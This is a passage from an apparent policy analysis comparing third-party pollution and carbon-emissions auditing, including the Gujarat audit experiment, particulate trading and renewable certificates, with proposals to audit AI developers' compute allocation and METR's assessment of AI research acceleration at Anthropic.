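Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They studied all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The usual system continued at 240 plants. At the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

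- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

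Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then check the accuracy of the auditors' reports in both groups against the repeat readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for dust in boiler smoke, but the repeat readings showed that 59 percent exceeded it. The auditors' figures also clustered just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it.

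| Plants | Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | Repeat readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

The clustering is evidence that auditors lied because the repeat readings did not cluster in the same place. They would have if plants had cleaned their smoke just enough to pass. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors preferred a narrow pass because it was probably less likely to attract the regulator's attention than a wide one, and cheaper than properly measuring a very low reading.

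Across eight air and water pollutants, auditors under the usual system reported about 85 percent of readings as within the limits, compared with 56 percent in the repeat readings. The reforms cut this 29-percentage-point gap to about 5 points.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at other plants, so the difference was not simply due to better auditors working at the reformed plants. A direct comparison of these firms' reports with repeat readings pointed the same way but was too imprecise to be conclusive alone.

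### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reforms. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports a 28 percent fall in air and water pollutants. Most of the reduction came from water pollution, and the estimated change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

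The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than 50 percent over.

The size of the average fall in pollution is less certain than the change in auditors' reports, because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the usual system. Limiting the influence of the top 1 percent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue for leaving the extreme readings unadjusted, because these plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

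### Why nobody knows which reform worked

Every plant in the reformed group received all the changes, so the experiment cannot show the effect of any one change alone. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected the changes to depend on one another. An auditor paid from a central fund would still have a reason to please a plant that could replace the auditor. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. Without repeat checks, an assigned auditor could take a bribe, or keep the higher fee and invent the readings.

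Two comparisons suggest that the bonus for accuracy and the rechecking of auditors' work may each have made reports more accurate. Reported pollution at reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. At plants under the usual system, auditors reported more accurately if some of their work had recently been rechecked. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else that changed at the same time could explain either result.

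A government copying the experiment should therefore adopt all of its measures, not just the cheapest. Gujarat largely did. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development policy, the regulator approved random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so officials cannot steer a friendly one to a plant they favour. The plants still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price.

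The experiment ran for only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors. They estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

### Continuous monitors with and without penalties

Continuous monitoring, which a regulator might require to avoid the problem of auditors, had no short-term effect on emissions in a trial in Surat, according to IGC's *Building environmental regulation that enables growth*. EPIC India's *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) Emissions Trading Scheme* describes the trial, in which a lottery decided which of 373 factories got monitors first, and the monitors sent their readings to the regulator in real time.

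*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) explains that the law had not changed along with the equipment. The regulator could use a high reading to decide where to send an inspector, but only a sample taken in person could support a penalty.

The same researchers then helped the regulator create a market in permits for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. All 318 plants in the trial had to install monitors. A lottery assigned 162 to the market and 156 to the old rules. Plants in the market needed a permit for every kilogram they emitted in each four-to-six-week period, and could trade permits with each other. They also paid a deposit, from which the regulator could deduct a fine of 200 rupees for each kilogram emitted without a permit.

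The regulator enforced the fines from the first period. One plant emitted 4,716 kilograms but held permits for only 1,456, and paid 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost. It also had to close for two weeks because it had not paid its deposit.

Over ten periods between September 2019 and April 2021, plants in the market held enough permits 99 percent of the time. They emitted 20 to 30 percent less than plants outside it. Both groups had monitors, so the monitors alone cannot explain the difference. It reflects some mixture of trading, predictable fines and a cap that proved stricter than the old rules. The trial cannot separate these effects, just as the Gujarat experiment could not separate the effects of its reforms. The emissions data came from the plants' monitors, and plants in the market had more to gain from a low reading, so any tampering would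 probably have exaggerated the effect.

The market's rule for missing data would suit compute logs. Like the EU's rule, it filled gaps with high emissions figures, which became more punitive as the share of missing data grew. Throughout, plants in the market reported more reliably than those outside it. The rule also needed exceptions. After a pandemic lockdown, it would have put 37 plants in breach even though many had been closed and emitted nothing, so the regulator gave them extra permits.

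For compute, a regulator could count any unlogged chip time as capped research unless the developer proved that the chips were idle or broken. The earlier monitoring trial suggests that a law requiring automatic compute records should also say that officials may base penalties on them. Otherwise, California could receive accurate monthly figures and still need a separate investigation before it could act.

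### Why auditors could not rescue carbon offsets

A carbon offset lets a company pay for an emissions cut elsewhere, such as protecting a forest, and count it against its own emissions. Auditors check each project before and after it earns credits. *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025), an editorial in *Science* by a former environmental official and a law professor, argues that these checks cannot guarantee that the credits are real.

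Giles and Coglianese base their argument on two kinds of bias. Auditors whom project developers choose and pay have a financial reason to be lenient. They also tend, often without noticing, to interpret doubtful evidence in a client's favour. Giles and Coglianese think this second bias is unusually strong for offsets because auditors must rely so much on judgement, above all about what would have happened without the project. Sellers, buyers and the registries that issue credits all gain when a project claims more credits, so nobody in the market pushes for a lower number.

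To see whether a few bad auditing firms were to blame, Giles and Coglianese looked at 95 projects that earlier research or news reports had identified as seriously overstated. All were registered with Verra, the largest registry. According to their summary, reproduced in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, 21 of the 33 auditors that Verra had approved had taken part in at least one of the 305 audits of these projects.

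That is evidence that bad approvals were not confined to a handful of firms. It is weaker evidence that the way auditors are paid caused the mistakes. The 305 audits were spread among 33 firms, about nine each, so many firms would appear on the list whatever the cause. The study also has no comparison group of auditors paid by somebody else. The Gujarat experiment does, but its auditors measured existing pollution and did not have to judge what would have happened otherwise.

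Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* replies that the party seeking certification pays for the audit in almost every industry ("Who else would?"). In Verra's view, oversight of auditors is what matters. Verra requires auditors to be accredited, has its staff review every audit before it issues credits, and began scoring auditors' performance in 2024. It suspended four auditors over 37 rice-growing projects. By its count, only four firms were responsible for most of the validations with identified problems, though 21 firms could still have been involved at least once.

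Gujarat's solution to the payment problem is to have plants pay a fixed price for an auditor they do not choose. Verra objects that offset projects differ too much for a standard fee. A registry could still set the fee for each project itself, or take bids from auditors and choose among them without involving the developer. Verra's own oversight also has a conflict of interest. Giles and Coglianese point out that its income rises with the number of credits claimed.

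Verra's better defence is that auditors check only whether a project followed the registry's rules. If those rules let a forest project overestimate the deforestation that would have happened without it, an honest auditor may approve an inflated number of credits. Changing who pays the auditor would not fix the rules. The auditors' trade association also says that issuing sound credits is the registry's responsibility. Giles and Coglianese answer that the market has nonetheless presented audits to buyers as proof that credits are real.

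The same distinction applies to compute. An auditor might correctly confirm that a developer followed the rules for sorting its jobs, even if those rules let useful capabilities research count as safety work. Bias is also a bigger risk in sorting jobs than in adding up GPU-hours, because the adding leaves little room for judgement.

### Few clients and few auditors

A developer that can choose its auditor could look for a lenient one, as the Gujarat plants did, and Illinois's audit requirement will need a safeguard against this. The pressure on auditors to be lenient could be stronger with only a handful of developers. If a law covered five companies and one dropped a strict auditor, that auditor would lose a fifth of its possible clients. AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators, which would remove the threat of dismissal. A fee that the state sets and collects from every developer would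 come closest to the Gujarat design.

Random assignment does less to keep auditors independent when few firms are qualified. If there are three such firms and the state randomly picks one for each developer every year, each firm has about a 70 percent chance of auditing a particular developer at least once in three years. Both sides would expect to meet again, and the firm might hope for other work from the developer in the meantime. Banning that other work would matter more than assigning auditors at random.

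Having few developers to audit is also an advantage. Gujarat's regulator oversees about 20,000 plants, and its auditors spent roughly three days a year at each one they checked. A state could afford to keep a team at each of five AI companies all year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn a client's books, which would suit a company with complicated computing systems.

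Long assignments carry a risk that the experiment did not test. Duflo and colleagues cite psychology research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The experiment's auditors had little chance to become so involved because they visited only three times a year, but evaluators who work beside a developer's staff every day would have a much greater chance, even if the state paid them.

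Repeat checks also need a second group of experts. In Gujarat, the experts came from engineering colleges that never audited the same class of plant for a fee, so they had no clients there to protect. For AI, universities or government laboratories could do these checks if they can hire people who understand large computing clusters, though such people may well have worked for a developer or hope to work for one later.

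Duflo and colleagues note that a market with few audit firms can encourage honesty, because each has a valuable reputation to lose. They add that in the United States, even very concentrated audit markets have failed without public oversight.

### Access and readings that nobody can repeat

A pollution auditor needs access to the factory but can then take a sample without the owner's help. An AI auditor depends on the developer for the job logs, the software to read them, and staff who can explain what a project was for. METR also relies on access the company grants when it works inside Anthropic. A developer that dislikes an auditor's questions could answer slowly or narrowly without openly refusing. Having the state assign auditors would not solve this unless the law also gave them a right to the records and treated delay as a violation.

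The repeat readings in Gujarat worked because a factory that pollutes one week usually pollutes the next, whereas a finished computing job leaves no similar ongoing activity to sample. An auditor could recount GPU-hours from protected logs or rerun a small piece of the work, but either check would test only whether the job happened as reported.

For a job's purpose, the closest substitute is a second opinion. A regulator could give another team the same random sample of jobs, without the first team's answers, and compare the two sets of labels. But agreement would not prove the labels were right, because both teams might have relied on the developer's description. Paying a bonus for agreement, as Gujarat did for matching readings, could encourage auditors to guess the usual answer.

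Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They considered repeat readings a good substitute because pollution varies unpredictably anyway. Secret changes may be easier to use with compute. A regulator could arrange with one senior employee at a developer to add a few mislabelled jobs to the records, note the correct labels, and count how many the auditor finds. The test would measure how well auditors detect the kinds of mislabelling the regulator had thought of, and the auditor's fee could depend on the score.

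## First published figures and outside checks at AI developers

No AI developer has yet published an audited account of how it divides its computing power. Outsiders have scorecards of what companies disclose, one week of figures from Anthropic, and METR's report on an eleven-week investigation inside that company. A carbon auditor would ask whether each of these follows stated criteria and states its scope, whether the people who checked it were free to publish, and whether somebody else could repeat the work.

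### Scorecards of disclosure

Researchers at Stanford University and other institutions have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. It scores developers on 100 items, with one point for each item they disclose about their main model, such as the data and computing used to train it.

In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The researchers added new items to the index and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, which may explain part of the fall.

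The index publishes its criteria, and anyone can repeat the scoring from the same public documents. But it records whether a company gave a figure without checking that the figure is right. The first edition's criterion for training compute required only one significant figure. A developer that reported 1 × 10^25 FLOP would have earned the point even if the true total was anywhere from 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU's threshold.

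*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined environmental disclosure for 754 notable AI models from 2010 to early 2025. It counted disclosure as direct if the developer reported energy use or emissions, and as indirect if the developer released the model's parameters or training compute data, which outsiders could use to estimate them.

No developer made a direct disclosure before 2019. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10 percent of that year's models, then fell as developers kept more about their products secret. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models came with no disclosure of either kind. In May 2025, models without any disclosure handled 84 percent of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many developers' models.

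These results probably make developers look more open about compute than they are. A model that anyone can download counts as an indirect disclosure even if its developer never gave a compute figure.

Without data from developers, journalists repeated a weak estimate. Luccioni and colleagues looked at 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use. In 53 of them, the journalist wrote that a query takes about 3 watt-hours, or ten times as much energy as a Google search. The estimate was not based on measurements of ChatGPT, but combined a remark by the chairman of Google's parent company about the likely cost of an AI exchange with a figure for searches that Google had published in 2009.

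### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. EconoTimes reports that the company put AI-driven research and development at about 12 percent for the same week. The two shares may overlap, because the first is based on the purpose of the work and the second on who or what does it. If an AI agent ran a safety experiment, the same GPU-hours could count toward both.

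Anthropic's figures have stated criteria. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company set out its methods so that other developers could make the same measurements. However, Anthropic wrote the criteria itself, and they depend on a disputed distinction between safety research and other research.

The shares cover only research and development compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company's compute allocation, research that does not improve capabilities takes 4 percent of all compute but 6 percent of research compute. A reader who compared one developer's share of total compute with another's share of research compute would see a difference even if both developers allocated their compute identically.

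A single week may also be unrepresentative. Suppose a developer normally uses 100 units of research compute a week, 6 of them for safety. If a large training run doubles its research compute for one week, the safety share falls to 3 percent even though the safety work is unchanged. A yearly emissions inventory averages out unusual weeks. Anthropic presents its figures as a snapshot and expects them to change if developers agree to slow down.

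Wheatley quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Anthropic plans to have its embedded outside evaluators monitor these measurements, but the July shares are still self-reported. According to a secondary summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through METR's investigation. If that is right, the most relevant outside check on compute allocation so far ended without a result.

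### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR investigated how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. It assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received from Anthropic, which includes measurements from different stages of training, the compute used in each, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models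 itself. METR was therefore like an auditor who can question staff and recalculate a client's figures but does not take independent measurements.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The table gives the later rate as a multiple of the earlier one.

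| Analysis | Later rate compared with earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about how hard the tests are. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative methods fit the data about equally well, so the public data alone allow anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a threefold increase. Most of the team settled on a roughly twofold increase after seeing non-public evidence.

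The finding also applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results software can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautioned that progress on messier work might not have sped up as much. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent increase look larger.

Employees' own estimates were very different. Brinsa reports that staff who answered informal polls thought Anthropic's best internal model sped up their work about twelvefold on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the chips to run it, and the idea may not work.

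### What the private version showed

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, Brinsa reports. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Chan and Huamani quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

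The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold at a factor of two. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if capabilities are improving at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research. Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it might imminently meet this test. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks the company had already met it.

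METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's estimate uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its comparison period, which may differ from the period in Anthropic's policy, so a doubling on METR's measure does not necessarily meet the company's test.

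A statement that falls just under a limit warrants checking, as the readings from Gujarat's factories did. One such statement does not establish a pattern, and the private estimate was also below two. But readers of the public version could not tell how close to the limit the company thought it was, or how uncertain the company was.

### Anthropic's right to redact

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether the findings depended significantly on the removed material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely.

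A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe. According to Bot Mutiny, the list includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore see what information is missing, but METR says they must rely on its judgement about that information more than would be ideal.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

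This reason has some merit. If outsiders want AI development to slow down, publishing Anthropic's best methods for every developer to use would work against that goal. But the same reason would apply to almost any detailed evidence of rapid progress, which is the evidence that matters most in such a report. Anthropic also decided for itself how far the reason applied.

Carbon auditors also keep evidence confidential, so readers of an emissions report see the auditor's conclusion but not the fuel invoices or working papers. But the auditor had to apply a set of rules, and in the EU ETS a public authority approved the monitoring plan and an accreditation body supervises the verifier. METR did not have to apply any such rules, and nobody oversees METR and Anthropic in an equivalent way. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which could let officials see the full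 evidence without giving it to rivals.

METR has had less control over the text in other work for Anthropic. For its evaluation of the Claude Mythos 5.1 model in September, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version (METR, 2026). Readers therefore cannot tell what Anthropic changed. A right to redact, combined with a duty to mark every important redaction, is better for readers than a right to edit.

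In May, METR (2026) also published criticism of Anthropic, finding that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with weaknesses in sample size, framing and the detail of its questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* used stated criteria, including whether Anthropic had provided enough information to support each major claim. Much of the evidence behind the report was private, and METR did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate.

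That record is some evidence of independence, because the Gujarat auditors who depended on their clients seldom reported a failure. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had also discussed a job with Anthropic, during this period or earlier, and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

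The assessment is weak on repeatability. Another group could redo the calculations that use published test scores, but it would need the redacted data to reconstruct the final judgement and an invitation from Anthropic to collect new data.

### Whether research compute explains the acceleration

METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR's conclusion leaves out the compute researchers use for experiments. A company can run thousands of small experiments to find a better method, and few of those operations count toward the finished model's training total.

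Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress depends on research labour and research compute:

Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and by AI. Doubling labour alone would make progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling research compute alone would make progress 1.37 times as fast. Doubling both would double the rate of progress.

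If AI lets researchers test twice as many ideas, the company has good reason to double the compute available for testing them. If it does, extra labour accounts for 55 percent of the acceleration and extra compute for 45 percent. Taking 55 percent of METR's 80 percent reduces AI's own share to 44 percent, which is consistent with Tadepalli's claim that it was below half. This is also a reason to restrict research compute, since doing so would directly limit one of the two causes of the acceleration.

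Tadepalli's argument is weak where it infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. If chips were scarce or the company needed them for customers, research compute may have grown more slowly than labour, and AI would deserve more of the credit. There is also disagreement about whether credit should include indirect effects. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made experiments easier to set up, AI also indirectly caused the part credited to that compute.

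Outside estimates of spending cannot establish how much compute a developer uses for training. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Those totals include the cost of serving customers, and spending also changes with prices.

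A regular allocation report could help, but only if it gave amounts as well as shares. If a developer's total compute quadruples while the share for research falls from 70 to 50 percent, its research compute still grows almost threefold, but a reader who saw only the percentages would think it had shrunk. The monthly shares in SB 27 would not be enough to test Tadepalli's argument unless the state also published total compute.

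### An audit for allocation reports

Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a third-party auditor would verify a developer's allocation report against a log of all its computing. The auditor would first need to check that the log is complete. A developer with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million GPU-hours available in two weeks, so the logged jobs and idle time should add up to that figure. If the chip count is right, an auditor can check this without judging what any job was for.

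Sorting the jobs is harder. Readers could partly check the sorting using the random sample of about 30 project descriptions in each report. If 10 percent of the compute outside the capabilities category belonged in it, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one wrongly sorted project. If only 2 percent did, the chance would be about 45 percent. Readers would still have to recognise the mistake from a short description.

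The design does well on the right to publish, because each report would include any discrepancies the auditor found that remain unresolved. A second auditor could repeat the work if the developer preserved the log. Dean and Larsen expect the threat of penalties for false reports to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully themselves. They acknowledge that executives could still deceive the auditor, or that employees could do so without the executives' knowledge.

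Dean and Larsen do not think their basic design is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies strong reasons to evade it. They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. The 6 percent figure therefore applies to a stricter audit than the basic steps of logging, sorting, publishing and checking. It is also an estimate for a proposed system, whereas the error rates from Gujarat came from repeat readings at real factories.

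The effect of a 6 percent error depends on whether it is a percentage of the reported figure or of all compute. In Dean and Larsen's example of a developer that has slowed down, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute. If the error is 6 percent of the reported figure, the true share would be between about 19 and 21 percent. If it is 6 percent of all compute, the true share could be as high as 26 percent, and the developer would be doing 30 percent more capabilities research than it reported. That error would also be larger than the entire 4 percent share for non-capabilities research in their original example. An auditor could then confirm that a developer had made a large cut in capabilities research, but not whether it had met a small minimum for safety.

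## How firms lowered reported emissions without lowering emissions

A company can report lower emissions without reducing the amount of greenhouse gas entering the atmosphere, even if it falsifies no data and leaves no gaps in its inventory. Researchers have documented four ways of doing this: buying certificates for renewable electricity, buying credits measured against an inflated forecast, making extra waste gas to earn credits for destroying it, and selling dirty plants. Most of the firms followed the rules, so an auditor who checked only for compliance would have found little to object to.

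### One data centre, two figures for its electricity

Power from every station on a grid mixes, so nobody can tell which station supplied a particular building. Since 2015, the GHG Protocol has therefore asked companies with electricity contracts to report two scope 2 figures, as its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains. The location-based method multiplies the electricity a company uses by the average emissions rate of the local grid. The market-based method instead uses the emissions rates of the generators the company has chosen to pay.

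Firms usually prove that choice with a renewable energy certificate. A wind or solar farm receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates. It can sell the certificate with the electricity, or separately ("unbundled") to a buyer that gets its electricity from another supplier. Either way, the buyer counts one megawatt-hour of its own use as free of emissions.

Microsoft's data centres in Boydton, Virginia, used 3,113,847 megawatt-hours in the year to June 2025, according to its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). The grid region that covers most of Virginia and the Carolinas emitted an average of 593.1 pounds (269 kilograms) of carbon dioxide equivalent per megawatt-hour in 2023, according to the US EPA's *eGRID2023 Summary Tables* (2025). The table applies that average to Boydton.

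| Method | Electricity that counts as emitting | Reported emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 3,113,847 MWh | 838,000 tonnes |
| Market-based, with certificates for 80 percent | 622,769 MWh | 168,000 tonnes |
| Market-based, with certificates for all of it | None | 0 |

The market-based rows are illustrative because Microsoft doesn't publish market-based figures for individual sites. For all of North America, it reports 6.27 million tonnes of location-based emissions and 1,232 tonnes of market-based emissions. If the same ratio held at Boydton, its market-based figure would be under 200 tonnes.

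A company that helps to finance a new wind farm gets almost no credit under the location-based method, because the wind farm barely changes the average emissions of the company's grid. The market-based method sensibly gives the company credit, but it gives the same credit to a company that buys certificates from a dam built decades ago.

### Certificates and climate targets

Old dams supply many of the certificates. *Ensuring low-emission electricity purchasing requires a broader systems perspective* reports that hydropower accounted for 90 percent of the certificates that companies and utilities used in Germany in 2017. Generators more than 20 years old supplied 83 percent, and nearly half came from Norway. These plants would have kept running without the small extra income from certificates, which have historically cost less than €3 per megawatt-hour. At €3, covering Boydton's electricity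 would cost about €9 million a year, or €11 for each tonne removed from reported emissions.

In *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, Bjørn and colleagues (2022) studied 115 companies whose targets the Science Based Targets initiative had approved. The initiative checks corporate targets against the Paris climate agreement. Certificates accounted for most of the fall in scope 2 emissions that the companies reported from 2015 to 2019, according to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*. They let some firms announce reductions three times as large as they otherwise could have, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Firms inflate green energy claims, study finds*.

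With the certificates removed, the companies' combined scope 2 emissions were no longer falling fast enough to meet the agreement's 1.5°C goal. If the practice continued, 42 percent of the scope 2 cuts they had pledged would not reduce actual pollution, according to the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits*. These results depend on a judgement Bjørn and colleagues took from earlier research, that buying certificates seldom leads anyone to build new generators.

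Buying certificates can greatly lower a company's reported emissions. In February 2025, Microsoft stopped using unbundled certificates bought on short contracts. Its market-based scope 2 emissions rose from 259,090 tonnes to 2.71 million tonnes in a year, while its location-based emissions rose by 21 percent. S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026) argues that the change makes Microsoft's reported emissions look worse but could do more for the climate, if Microsoft follows through on its contracts for new power plants.

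In the same year, Microsoft reported that 100 percent of its electricity was renewable. Its own generation and contracts matched 93 percent of the electricity it used, and it reached 100 percent by also counting the renewable part of the ordinary grid supply. Deloitte, which gave limited assurance on the emissions figures, warned that different but acceptable methods might have produced "materially different amounts".

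Technology companies also use certificates to lower the emissions they report for their suppliers. Mooldijk and Fraser (2026), in *Accounting for real decarbonisation of tech supply chains*, call this malpractice, because the GHG Protocol's current rules allow the market-based method only for scope 2. Apple reports 8.1 million tonnes from manufacturing in 2025 by the market-based method and 32.3 million by the location-based method. Unbundled certificates covered 55 percent of the renewable electricity that its suppliers claimed. Another 39 percent came from power purchase agreements, long contracts that can help a developer finance a new wind or solar farm. A location-based figure excludes these contracts as well as the certificates, so it would not show any contribution they made to new supply.

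### The dispute over hourly matching

A certificate currently counts for a whole year, so a company can set solar power generated at noon in July against the electricity it uses on a January night. In October 2025 the GHG Protocol proposed that large companies match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour. The power would also have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to them.

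Suppose Boydton runs at a constant rate and buys enough solar certificates to cover its yearly use, but the solar farms generate for only ten hours a day. It would report zero emissions under annual matching, but hourly matching would count emissions from the electricity it uses in the other fourteen hours, about 489,000 tonnes at the grid average. The proposal would normally give a higher figure, because it replaces the grid average with an emission factor for electricity that nobody has claimed or, if no such factor is available, one based on fossil fuels. To lower the figure, the company would have to buy wind or nuclear power, pay for batteries, or move some of its computing to the daytime.

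The gap for a real company can be smaller. In an article for the computer architecture group SIGARCH, Google engineer David Patterson puts the company's 2023 emissions at 135 kilograms per megawatt-hour by the market-based method, 212 with hourly matching and 366 by location. Google bought no unbundled certificates that year, while such certificates covered 58 percent of Amazon's energy and 53 percent of Microsoft's.

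Google is the best-known supporter of hourly matching. Vodafone, AstraZeneca and Iron Mountain's data-centre business also back a coalition for round-the-clock clean power, according to a briefing by NewClimate Institute (2024), a research group that favours hourly matching. Supporters argue that annual matching sends buyers to the cheapest projects, many of which developers would have built anyway. Hourly matching would make companies pay for clean power when it is scarce. Environmental groups also say, in a letter published by ECOS (2026), that the stricter rules would stop large users from shifting costs onto other customers.

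Amazon, Meta and Salesforce prefer to judge a renewable energy purchase by the emissions it displaces, according to Net Zero Compare. For example, they would build a solar farm where it would replace coal power emitting 900 kilograms per megawatt-hour rather than gas power emitting 400, even if their data centres were in the gas-powered region. In April 2026 more than 60 companies, including Amazon and Apple, asked the GHG Protocol to make hourly matching optional, according to Insurance Journal's *Apple, Amazon Push Back on Stricter Emissions Reporting Rules* (2026). They warned that requiring it would discourage long contracts with renewable developers and burden small companies most.

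Matthew Brander, who worked on the Bjørn study and sat on the GHG Protocol's working group until January 2026, replied that current rules let companies claim electricity they could not physically have used. Michael Gillenwater, another member of the group, criticised the companies for defending annual matching but doubted that the new rules would help the environment.

Brander's point about accuracy is hard to rebut, but it is less certain that hourly matching would cut more emissions. The case for it rests largely on models of power grids, and the result would depend on how many buyers gave up instead of complying. The companies warn that many would, but that is also a prediction, and these companies would have to report higher emissions under the new rule.

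The proposal drew little support in the public consultation. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) reports that, of the 909 respondents who rated hourly matching, 22 percent supported it and 70 percent gave it little or no support. The latter share was 82 percent among companies, which made up almost half of the respondents. Excluding companies, only about a third of respondents supported it. Campaign groups and academics split almost evenly. Support was strongest among software and data firms, some of which would presumably sell the tools for compliance.

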